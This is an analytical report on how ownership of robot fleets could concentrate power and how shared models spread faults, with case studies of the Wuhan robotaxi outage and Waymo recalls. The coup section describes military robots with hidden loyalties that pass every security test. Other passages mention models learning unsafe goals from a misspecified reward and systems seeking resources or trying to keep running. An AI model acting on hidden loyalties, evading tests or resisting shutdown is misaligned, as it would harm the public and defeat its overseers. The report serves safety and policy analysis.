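Robot owners could gain power over people who depend on them for wages, goods or services. Perlo and colleagues argue that robots could raise the returns to capital and make employers depend less on workers, and so respond less to their needs. Consumers could also come to depend on robot owners, because companies without robots might be unable to match the owners' productivity.

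Perlo and colleagues think control of robots may bring larger gains than control of software, because human strength and energy limit essential work such as growing food and building shelter. In their example, a wealthy businesswoman invests in a fleet of humanoid robots, while people without enough capital have to rent theirs. The renters could lose the robots' labour through a price rise or a cancelled contract.

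How robots affect workers' bargaining power depends on which jobs remain. A warehouse with 500 pickers stops if they all go on strike. If robots do four-fifths of the picking, a strike by the remaining 100 pickers stops only a fifth of it, so the company can hold out much longer. But if the remaining 100 workers are the ones who repair the robots, they can still stop the whole warehouse, and there are fewer of them to organise.

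Competition among robot makers protects customers much more than it protects workers. If ten companies rent out cheap robots, none of them can dictate terms to a warehouse, because the warehouse can switch to another supplier. But it can also replace its pickers just as easily as if there were only one supplier. Workers therefore lose bargaining power whether or not the industry is concentrated, though concentration determines whether that power passes to many owners or a few.

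Perlo and colleagues present economic and political power as one of many risks of embodied AI. They don't estimate how likely or how large the effect is, and they deal mainly with civilian robots. They suggest that the concentration of corporate power could eventually help someone carry out a coup involving robots, but they don't work out how.

### Influence over government

An owner can turn economic power into political influence without breaking any law. Profits pay for lobbying, and lobbying may bring favourable rules and public contracts, which increase profits. In a survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts also described feedback between commercial and political power, as well as economies of scale in computing.

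A government that uses a company's robots is in a weaker position to regulate that company. For example, a health ministry might run 10,000 hospital robots on one company's model. The ministry could fine the company, but if the company withdrew the model, the hospitals would have no one to move patients and deliver medicines the next morning. Officials could take this risk into account even if the company never made the threat openly.

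Robots could give an owner information as well. Perlo and colleagues warn that bad actors in companies or governments could use robots' data to track people's movements around the clock and suppress dissent. A home robot could also repeat its developer's political views. Phones and chatbots already make some of this possible, but a robot can carry its cameras into rooms where nobody has installed one.

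Governments have strong powers to counter this influence. They can tax robot owners, write competition rules and avoid relying on a single supplier. A ministry could also require the right to run a supplier's AI model on its own computers, so that the supplier could not switch it off. However, Saeri and colleagues worry that competition tempts AI developers to lobby for weaker regulation. Developers and governments, whom the experts considered most responsible for preventing harm, could then both become less careful at the same time.

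Influence over government is probably the most immediate of the three dangers. A company doesn't need robot soldiers to gain it, and a few thousand machines can make the company hard to replace in one hospital system or port. This influence is also the easiest of the three to reverse while elections still work and the government can find another supplier.

### Physical force and loyalty

A coup is an illegal seizure of power, usually by people already inside the state. Its leaders normally need officers to pass on orders, soldiers to obey them and officials to keep government offices running. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove much of this need. A very small group, or even one person, might then be able to take over an established democracy.

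A president or general could gain political power by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The replacement might look like an ordinary modernisation programme, and the leader might already have the legal right to command those forces. Human soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, but a military robot would do so only if its developers had designed it to and nobody had since removed that part of the software.

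Hidden loyalties could give similar power to someone at the company that makes the AI. Davidson and his co-authors describe military robots that pass every security test and, after the army deploys them, take part in a coup on behalf of the person who arranged their training. Testers might miss the loyalty if it affected the robots only in situations the tests did not cover. If several parts of the state used the same model, one hidden loyalty could be present in all of them.

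The third danger in the Forethought report is exclusive access, in which a few senior people in a company or government have far better AI than anyone else. They could use it for strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design. This could let them gain power gradually, and they might not need robots until late in the process. A founder whom the board cannot dismiss, such as Musk at SpaceX, would face one fewer check on his power.

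States hold most of the weapons, so a company that sent warehouse robots against an army would lose quickly. That advantage would offer little protection against someone who controlled the robots in a few well-placed military units, because that person would have the state's own weapons. Coup leaders rarely try to defeat the whole army, and some historical coups succeeded with a few battalions because the remaining forces did not intervene.

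This reply depends on armies giving machines jobs that let them use force without a person's approval. Perlo and colleagues noted in 2025 that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat. Armies can also keep people in the chain of command and buy from several independent suppliers, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend for critical systems. The danger therefore depends more on what armies buy and how they use it than on how many humanoid robots work in shops.

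### What robots add to software

Software can already write propaganda, search camera footage, break into computers and plan an operation. But anyone who wants to use AI to block a doorway, arrest someone or replace a damaged power cable still needs people to carry out its instructions, and those people can refuse.

Robots could remove this last need for human cooperation. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill discuss a first phase of rapid industrial growth in which AI directs human labour, followed by a phase of machines that can reproduce themselves. In the first phase, workers who get instructions from AI through a headset can still refuse to follow them. The argument that owning robots could lead to political power becomes much stronger only in the second phase.

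Robots take longer to accumulate than software and are harder to hide. A developer can copy a model onto thousands of computers in a day, but each robot needs motors and batteries and has to be built in a factory. Other governments and companies can see the factories going up and may notice large orders for parts, so they have some time to respond.

### How long a million robots would take

If sales doubled every year from the 7,000 humanoids that The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports for 2025, the number sold t years later would be:

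7,000 × 2ᵗ

This gives sales of 896,000 robots in 2032 and about 1.8 million in 2033, so yearly sales pass one million in the eighth year. Total sales to date pass one million a year earlier. If every robot kept working, about 3.6 million would be in use by the end of 2033.

Hyundai plans to build 30,000 Atlas humanoids a year. At that rate, building one million would take about 33 years, and the early ones would wear out long before the last was built. If each robot lasted ten years, Hyundai's fleet would never exceed 300,000.

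In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) start from a higher estimate of 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 and find that production has been doubling every six months. If that trend continued, production would pass one million a year in 2028. They don't trust the trend, because it starts from a tiny number and many buyers wanted robots for research or marketing. They also estimate what might happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027, which would create enormous demand.

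| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| 30,000 robots a year, Hyundai's planned capacity | One million built after about 33 years |
| Sales double yearly from 7,000 in 2025 | More than one million sold a year from 2033 |
| Production doubles every six months from 16,000 in 2025 | About one million made a year in 2028 |
| Sudden demand at the end of 2027, as Denain and Rivière estimate | 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |

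The most immediate limit is the supply of reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's high speed into enough force to lift a limb. In Denain and Rivière's design, a humanoid needs six planetary reducers, a type used in joints that carry a lot of weight. World production is about 3 million a year, enough for only 500,000 humanoids even if no other industry bought any. A new factory could be ready in six to nine months in China with unlimited funding, but in most Western countries it would take two years or more.

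Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people would be needed to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Anyone who wanted robots in order to stop depending on people would therefore need the cooperation of these workers first.

The United States has about 170 million people in its civilian labour force and 1.3 million on active military duty. A million robots would equal 0.6 per cent of the labour force but about three-quarters of the active military. If each robot worked at human speed for 140 hours a week, compared with a person's 40, a million robots would do the work of 3.5 million people, or about 2 per cent of the labour force. If sales doubled every year from 7,000, the number of robots in use would not pass 170 million until 2039, even if none wore out.

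### Why a count does not measure force

Amazon has a million warehouse robots, which is most of the number of people in the active US military, but the robots move goods around buildings designed for them. China's factories have about 2 million industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The country's armed forces have about as many active members, but most of the robots are arms fixed in place on production lines.

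A better measure would include only robots that the owner can command, that work, and that are able to do the job where the owner needs it. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 humanoids. If 40 per cent accept its remote commands, 70 per cent of these are charged and in working order, and 10 per cent of the remainder are close enough and suitable, the company has:

100,000 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 2,800 usable robots

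A force of 2,800 armed machines would be negligible in a war but could be dangerous near a parliament. The calculation treats the percentages as independent, but a single decision could change several of them. For example, if the government cut the mobile network, all the robots that needed a model in a distant data centre would become useless.

A robot maker could have almost no machines to use in a takeover if customers control the ones they bought. Even if the maker can still install software on them, it could probably use them this way only once, because customers who saw their robots leave the building would start switching them off.

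Robots also need electricity and repairs. At the breakdown rate of the 96 AgiBot robots in the phone-packing experiment, a fleet of 10,000 would have a breakdown about every 13 seconds. Technicians and electricity workers could refuse to help, just as soldiers can. An owner with its own batteries, spare parts and repair robots would depend less on these workers. A coup might also be over before most of the fleet needed maintenance, though holding the country afterwards would take much longer.

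Drones may be a better measure of robotic force than humanoids. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16 million drones in 2025, a thousand times their figure for humanoids. They also note that production of small attack drones for the war in Ukraine began in small workshops and grew to more than 2 million a year. Drones can kill people and watch streets, but they are much less useful for searching a building or guarding prisoners. Because drones are easy to make, governments and rival groups can build them too, so a company with a large humanoid fleet would not have a monopoly on robotic force.

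### Robots that build robots

These estimates could be much too low if robots built most new robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI can do all the mental work in the economy and that robots then take over the physical work, including building robots and their factories. They estimate that this system could double in size about once a year with existing manufacturing technology. They expect later technology to shorten the doubling time, eventually to weeks or days if manufacturers learn to build machines at a very small scale.

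AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar first figure by another method. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to calculate that physical output could double roughly every year if machines did all the work.

A stock of one million robots would have to double about 7.4 times to reach 170 million, one for each member of the US labour force. That would take a little over seven years if the stock doubled every year, and about 52 days if it doubled every week. If it doubled only every eight years, as the production of robot arms has recently, it would take about 60 years.

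Both yearly estimates start from the point when AI and robots can already do almost everything. They describe how quickly robots could spread if the second premise were already true, so they aren't evidence for it. Full automation matters a great deal because if robots made every part except reducers, and only people could make those, robot production could grow no faster than the supply of reducers. Denain and Rivière leave robots building robots out of most of their analysis because they expect it to matter only once many capable robots are already at work.

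Fast growth would also make rivals less of a check on the leading company. Suppose two companies each start with 100,000 robots and double their fleets yearly, but one starts three years before the other. When the second company starts, the first has 800,000 robots, and its fleet stays eight times as large. If the fleets doubled weekly, a 13-week lead would make the first company's fleet more than 8,000 times as large. Shortages of metals, land or energy might stop the leader before then, but rivals would have very little time to catch up.

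Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. For example, a country that started with a fifth of world output and doubled its output every year would match all the others combined after two years if they did not grow. They also discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in rapid industrial growth even if they had lost the race to develop the most advanced AI. In either case, a robot company might matter less as an independent power than as part of the industry its government could command.

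### What AI experts expect

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or rights. The experts did this once assuming that governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones.

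Power centralisation had the fourth-highest average severity, at 3.47 out of 5, only 0.02 behind the three risks that tied for first. The experts gave it an 18.0 per cent chance of catastrophe without additional measures (95 per cent confidence interval: 12.1 to 24.8 per cent). In a separate question covering all 24 risks, 23.5 per cent of the experts chose it as one of their three greatest concerns. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 per cent.

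The survey defined power centralisation as the concentration of power and resources through AI in general, including unfair distribution of the benefits, so these figures do not give the probability of a coup with robots. An expert who expected large economic losses could have given the same answer as one who feared the end of democracy. The 18 per cent is also less remarkable because the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

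The experts may also be more worried than other well-informed people. They chose which risks they knew enough to rate, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Of the whole group, 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with accurate track records do. They found particularly strong disagreement about risks with no historical record to calibrate against, including power centralisation.

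The experts were less hopeful about preventing power centralisation than about preventing some other serious risks. They estimated that practical measures would lower its chance of causing a catastrophe by 7 percentage points, to 11 per cent. For competitive dynamics, the risk that a race between companies or states leads them to release unsafe AI, they estimated a fall of about 10 points, from 16.6 to 7 per cent. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often the ones best placed to profit from it.

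## How one fault can spread through a fleet that shares a model

Robots could also cause harm on a large scale without anyone intending it. A thousand warehouse robots with the same model may all make the same mistake, whereas human workers make different mistakes at different times. One bad update could also stop all the robots within minutes. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single fault makes many machines fail together because they share a component, a model or an update. The best-documented recent examples come from driverless taxis, which are also embodied AI. In March 2026, more than 100 of them stopped in traffic on the same evening in Wuhan, China.

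### From the developer to the robot

Suppose a company runs 10,000 warehouse robots and wants them to handle glass bottles better. Its engineers retrain the model on new recordings, test it and sign it digitally. Each robot downloads the new version overnight, checks the signature and restarts.

Errors can enter during training. If the recordings show few wet bottles, the model may grip wet bottles too loosely, and every copy will have the same weakness. The engineers may also reward the wrong behaviour. If they score the model only on bottles moved per hour, it may learn to swing the arm close to people. Perlo and colleagues include such misspecified goals among the causes of accidents. They also imagine a swarm of robots that gets stuck in a jam and runs people over while trying to free itself.

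A model that pursues an unintended goal can be dangerous without being hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system may seek more resources, or try to keep running, simply because this helps it complete its task. Current robot models mostly produce short movements, so ordinary mistakes are the more immediate problem. But an unintended goal could be harder to notice, because the robots might appear to work well until an unusual situation arose.

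Testing finds only the errors it happens to trigger. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 lifts, a test of 1,000 lifts has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Once the model is running on 10,000 robots that each lift 1,000 bottles a day, the fault occurs about 1,000 times a day. Simulation makes large tests cheaper, but Perlo and colleagues warn of a "reality gap", the persistent difficulty of getting models trained in simulation to behave as intended in the physical world.

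An update can cause a fault even when the model in it is good. The new software might be incompatible with the controller in the robot's hand, or it might stop the robot from restarting. A robot that can't start can't download a fix, so a technician has to repair it in person. If each repair took an hour, 100 technicians would need two and a half working weeks to fix the whole fleet, not counting travel.

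The digital signature protects the robots from unauthorized software only while the signing key stays secret. Someone who stole the key, or the password of an administrator with access to the whole fleet, could send software or commands that every robot would accept as genuine. According to Perlo and colleagues, robots also inherit weaknesses from language models that can let people get around their safety rules. A weakness found in one robot probably exists in all the others with the same model.

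After installation, the robots may still depend on a network. In AgiBot's experiment with 96 robots, the model ran in a data centre, so a lost connection would have left all of them without instructions. Robots that run the model on board can keep working if the connection fails, but they lose remote help and supervision.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how often a shared cause disables all the machines in a group, such as the backup pumps of a nuclear power station. Let p be the probability that one robot fails in a given period and β the fraction of its failures that come from a cause shared by the whole fleet. The probability that all N robots fail is then about:

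βp + ((1 − β)p)ᴺ

The first term is the probability of the shared failure. The second is the probability that every robot fails separately by coincidence.

In a fleet of 10,000 robots, with a failure probability of 0.001 per robot per day and a β of 0.1, ten robots fail each day on average. The probability that all 10,000 fail separately on the same day has more than 30,000 zeros after the decimal point. But the shared cause has a daily probability of 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, so the whole fleet fails on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the same probabilities applied per hour instead, the whole fleet would fail about once every 14 months.

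This danger isn't visible in the average of ten failures a day. Nine of the ten are separate failures, which technicians can deal with as they occur. The tenth comes from averaging a very rare shutdown of the whole fleet over many days with no shared failure. A company with enough technicians for ten or even 30 failures a day would be unprepared for the day the whole fleet stops.

Better motors and batteries would not make a fleet-wide failure less likely either. If they halved the number of separate failures, p would fall to 0.00055, but the chance of a fleet-wide failure would still be 1 in 10,000. β would rise from 10 to 18 per cent, because total failures would fall while shared failures stayed the same.

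The model leaves out several things that matter for robots:

- It assumes that a shared cause disables either the whole fleet or nothing, whereas a real fault may affect one city, one software version or one type of hand.
- It treats the risk as constant, though an update probably makes the next few hours more dangerous than an ordinary afternoon.
- It ignores chain reactions, such as stopped robots that block the path of working ones.
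- It counts failures but not the harm they do. Ten thousand robots that stop safely are an expensive nuisance, while ten thousand that drop what they are carrying could injure many people.

The value of β is also hard to measure. A company would need long records of failures and their causes, and a fleet that gets new software every month may change too quickly for old records to apply. The 10 per cent in the example is therefore an assumption, not a measurement from real robots.

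### The Wuhan outage

At about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports of driverless taxis stopped in the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, which ran hundreds of them in the city. Police said a "system malfunction" had stopped more than 100 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Carscoops reported around 200.

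Some taxis stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out. A few reportedly spent nearly two hours inside (The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). Police reported no injuries, although Carscoops mentions several collisions. One passenger said that his calls through the car's emergency button were repeatedly cut off and that he had to ring customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered (凤凰网科技, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026).

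Reports give two competing explanations for the outage. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, which draws on Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports a preliminary finding that Baidu's engineers had ordered moving cars to stop in place and collect data. Carscoops attributes this claim to an unnamed source. A later commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the outage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a safety rule that stopped the cars on the spot. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication breakdown more likely, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, but he was commenting soon after the outage.

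Neither explanation has enough evidence to confirm it, and each would require a different fix. If engineers stopped the cars, Baidu needs to limit how many vehicles one command can affect. If the connection failed, the cars need a better way to finish a journey or leave the road on their own. Either way, the cars' driving model could have been working normally.

Baidu suspended the Wuhan service the next day. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that residents saw some cars back on the streets from early July, a few with safety drivers, who can take over from the software. By early August people could book rides in three districts. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a limited restart, mostly on quieter suburban roads, and reports that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause of the failure or what it had changed.

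### Waymo's blackout and recalls

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a different kind of shared failure in December 2025. A substation fault cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they began sending requests for confirmation to a remote team. The Next Web (2026) reports that the surge of requests overwhelmed the system, and dozens of cars stopped and blocked streets. Waymo suspended the service and later updated the software.

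The cars shared a support system that couldn't handle so many requests at once. Suppose 20 people can each answer one request a minute. They can handle ten requests a minute, but if 300 cars send requests at the same moment, the last one waits 15 minutes. The beta-factor model doesn't account for this because the failure depends on how many cars need help at the same time.

In 2026 Waymo twice recalled almost its entire fleet because of software flaws. On 20 April an empty car in San Antonio drove onto a flooded road, and the water swept it into a creek. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the recall covered 3,791 cars, all of which had the defect, by the American road-safety regulator's estimate. Waymo sent every car an interim update the same day, without needing to contact customers, because it owned the fleet.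 WFTV's *Orlando-area Waymo vehicles affected by software recall* adds that the update tightened the limits on driving in bad weather and changed the maps while Waymo developed a permanent repair.

The second recall, in June, covered 3,871 cars that might enter motorway construction zones at speed. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) counts at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area. In one, police chased the car and a passenger thought he and his fiancée were going to die, according to WCBI's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo kept the cars off motorways while it worked on a fix.

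Every recalled car was believed to have the flaw, but only a few drove into a construction zone or a flood. A shared flaw makes many cars fail at once only if they meet the situation that triggers it at the same time. Construction zones are scattered, so Waymo had time to restrict the fleet after the first incidents. A storm over a whole city or a command sent to every car would leave much less time.

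The two recalls also show the advantage of remote updates. Waymo changed thousands of cars in a day, whereas a conventional recall might have taken months. But its quick repairs mostly stopped the cars from driving in certain places or weather. A hospital that relied on robots to deliver medicines might not be able to give up part of the service so easily.

### Common owners and common suppliers

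Two independent companies can suffer the same failure if they buy the same model. Conversely, one company may own two fleets with different models, so that an error in one model affects only half its robots. Suppose there are two fleets of 5,000 robots each, and each owner manages all its robots through one system. The number of robots that a fault could reach depends on what the fleets share:

| Arrangement | Error in one model | Theft of one owner's credentials |
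|---|---:|---:|
| Two owners, two models | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Two owners, one model | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| One owner, two models | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| One owner, one model | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If the two owners already use the same model, a merger does not change the risk from a model error. It increases the risk from stolen passwords or a mistaken command only if the new owner combines the management systems. If the owners use different models, the merged company has a financial reason to replace them with one, since it would otherwise pay to develop and test both. The merger could then increase both risks, though the increase in risk from a model error would come from the later engineering decision to use one model.

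The second row of the table assumes that each owner installs its own updates. If the supplier can update the robots directly, someone who stole its credentials could reach all 10,000, even though the owners are independent.

How a fault spreads also depends on how the supplier delivers the model. Companies that start from the same open model may inherit a flaw already in it, but a new mistake by the original developer does not reach their robots until they install the new version. If the model runs in the supplier's data centre, the supplier can change it for every customer at once.

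During the Wuhan outage, Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept running normally, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. This fits the idea that separate systems keep a fault from spreading. But the three companies have different owners and different technology, so we can't tell from this case which difference protected the rivals. The government responded to the outage by freezing new robotaxi licences for the whole industry, so the rivals were affected despite their independence.

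### Staged updates

A company can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few robots first. It might start with 100 of its 10,000 robots, then move to 1,000, and continue only if failures don't rise. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault at least once, the company needs about 3/f robot-days, where f is the probability that the fault appears in one robot on one day. If f is 1 in 1,000, that is about 3,000 robot-days, or 100 robots working for 30 days.

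The main drawback is that the other 9,900 robots keep the old software for a month, which could be dangerous if the update repairs a serious flaw. The company must also support two versions at once. Waymo's response to the flood would have been less useful if Waymo had tried the new weather limits on only 38 cars for a month.

Staged rollouts are also poor at catching rare faults. If Waymo had put the software with the construction-zone flaw on only 1 per cent of its cars, the expected number of incidents over the same period would have been 0.13 instead of 13. The chance of seeing at least one would have been about 12 per cent, assuming all the cars faced the same risk.

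A mistaken command can bypass staged updates, because it uses software that the robots already have. A company could limit how many robots one employee can command, or require a second person to approve an order to the whole fleet. These checks would slow down an emergency stop, so the company might exempt stop commands, but if the first account of the Wuhan outage is right, a stop command caused it.

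### Local stops and separate fallback systems

After a bad update, someone beside a robot can still stop it with a button that cuts the motor current. Local controls helped in Wuhan, where passengers could open the doors while they waited for remote staff. But a company with robots at 500 sites would need trained people at all of them, on every shift, and a passer-by could press the button for no good reason. A standing humanoid may also fall on someone when the button cuts its power.

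A fallback system can act without a person nearby. It is a small second computer, preferably with its own sensors and simple fixed rules, that takes over when the main model or the connection fails. It might lower whatever the robot is carrying, move the robot out of the way and then switch it off. If the main system fails across the fleet on one day in 10,000, and the fallback fails in one of every 100 such cases, both fail on one day in a million.

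This calculation holds only if the fallback is separate in practice. If both systems depend on the same camera, one dirty lens can disable both. If both receive the same update, one programming error may also disable both. Separate parts add cost, weight and power use. At $500 per robot, equipment for a fleet of 10,000 would cost $5 million, not including testing. The fallback will also sometimes stop a robot that was working properly.

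A fallback that only stops the machine may not be enough. If the lost-connection account of the Wuhan outage is correct, a safety rule stranded passengers in fast traffic. The July commentary by 凤凰网科技 describes a draft Chinese standard that would require a driverless car's on-board system to handle a lost connection. But to pull over safely, the car must recognise lanes and other vehicles, which makes the fallback more complex and harder to test.

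### Different models in one fleet

A company could also give half its robots one model and half another. In the beta-factor example, if the two halves share nothing else, the chance that both suffer a shared failure on the same day falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million. But either model can now fail, so the chance of losing at least half the fleet doubles to about 1 in 5,000. The average number of failed robots stays the same.

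Using two models therefore makes sense if losing the whole fleet is more than twice as harmful as losing half of it. A hospital might manage with half its delivery robots for a day by postponing routine deliveries, but losing all of them could delay urgent medicines. Two models bring little benefit to a company that loses the same income for every idle robot.

Using two models is expensive because the company has to develop or license, test and update both. Each model may also learn from only half the fleet's experience. In AgiBot's phone-packing experiment, the model trained with 16 robots failed more often than the one trained with 96. A company that divides its fleet to guard against rare shared failures could therefore make ordinary failures more frequent.

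The two models may also have the same weaknesses. The flaw behind Waymo's flood recall affected all 3,791 cars, across both the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system. Models from different companies could share a flaw too if they started from the same open model or learned from similar recordings.

A buyer can check for this by giving both models the same difficult tasks. If each fails in 2 per cent of trials and their failures are unrelated, both should fail together in only 0.04 per cent. If they fail together in 1 per cent, they share half their failures, and the second model offers much less protection than the buyer is paying for.

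## Whether fewer owners would make robots safer

A hospital that buys robots from two independent suppliers has some protection against a single fault affecting all of them. But competing suppliers may cut testing short to sell a capable robot first. Several formal models of AI races support this worry, and in most of them fewer competitors mean less danger. But their assumptions fit a contest for one enormous prize better than the sale of warehouse robots.

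### The case for fewer firms

Suppose two companies have robots that can lift patients out of bed, and both robots need another six months of testing. If only one company waits, it may lose the hospitals' contracts to the other. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes such situations among AI companies as a collective action problem, because all of them might prefer to be careful but each is worse off if it does so alone. If the two robot makers merged, they would no longer risk losing contracts to each other by waiting.

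A large company can also spread the cost of testing over more robots. To be 95 per cent confident that its robots seriously injure someone less than once in a million hours, a company needs about 3 million hours of operation without such an injury. If supervised testing costs $10 an hour, those hours cost $30 million. That is $300 per robot for a company with 100,000 robots, but $30,000 per robot for one with 1,000, which is close to AgiBot's entire revenue per humanoid in the first half of 2026. Large companies can also survive recalls more easily. Alphabet could afford to keep Waymo's cars off motorways while engineers worked on a fix, but a start-up with three months' cash might not survive such a pause.

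Inspectors would have fewer companies to visit. An authority with 40 inspectors could assign eight to each of five makers. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, so the same authority would have one inspector for every three or four companies there.

If fewer companies held dangerous robot technology, such as a model without limits on the use of force, there would be fewer places from which an employee or a hacker could steal it. But a single company can publish its model for anyone to download, so having few owners does not guarantee secrecy. A commentary in Lawfare argues that AI knowledge spreads anyway, because competitors rapidly copy and reverse-engineer it, and that racing ahead often helps them catch up.

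### The race to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present the best-known model of how competition makes AI developers less careful. The model describes a race to build the first very powerful AI, but they say it can apply to other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, n teams compete. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions don't affect the chance of disaster, because only the winner finishes its AI.

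Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, a weak team gains little by dropping its precautions.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2 and a hostility of 0.5, and each knows the other's capability. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.9, its score would be 0.7. The weaker team could beat that score with a safety level just under 0.5, which would give it almost a 50 per cent chance of success. Letting the stronger team win would be worth only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the weaker team, so the weaker team would cut its precautions.

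The stronger team can prevent this by lowering its own safety level to 0.8. To win, the weaker team would then have to lower its safety level below 0.4. It already gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 by letting the stronger team win, so it has nothing to gain by taking the risk. The stronger team wins, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

In general, when all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Adding teams usually shrinks the lead, because another team is more likely to be close behind, and the leader then takes more risk.

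If no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses the same safety level, µ/(en), again up to 1. With µ = 2 and e = 1, five teams each choose 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent, while two teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and his co-authors also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability. For a few sample values, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

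| Skill (µ) and hostility (e) | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| µ = 4, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| µ = 4, e = 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

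The danger falls when teams are less hostile to one another, and also when success depends more on skill than on risk-taking. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know neither their own progress nor one another's.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are slightly safer than two (a risk of 4.0 per cent compared with 4.7). Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging groups to merge, and think splitting them would help only in very specific situations.

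### Newer models of AI laboratories

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Faster research increases the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all the laboratories' value. A laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard by at least:

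Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how strongly they prefer to earn money sooner. κ measures how much a month's lead improves a laboratory's odds of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Nr rises with N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the hazard it creates, and κ(N − 1)π rises with N because each laboratory has more rivals to take the prize from.

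With Gan's numbers, the threshold is 5.0 per cent a month for two laboratories, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Gan presents these figures as an illustration, not an estimate. The 75 per cent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set κ so that three laboratories would race at the speed the scenario assumes.

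The model's results are still useful for comparison. Going from three laboratories to two through a merger lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, whereas a common limit on how much computing all three may use for research lowers it by 69 points, to 6 per cent. The limit reduces the risk about three times as much and leaves ownership unchanged.

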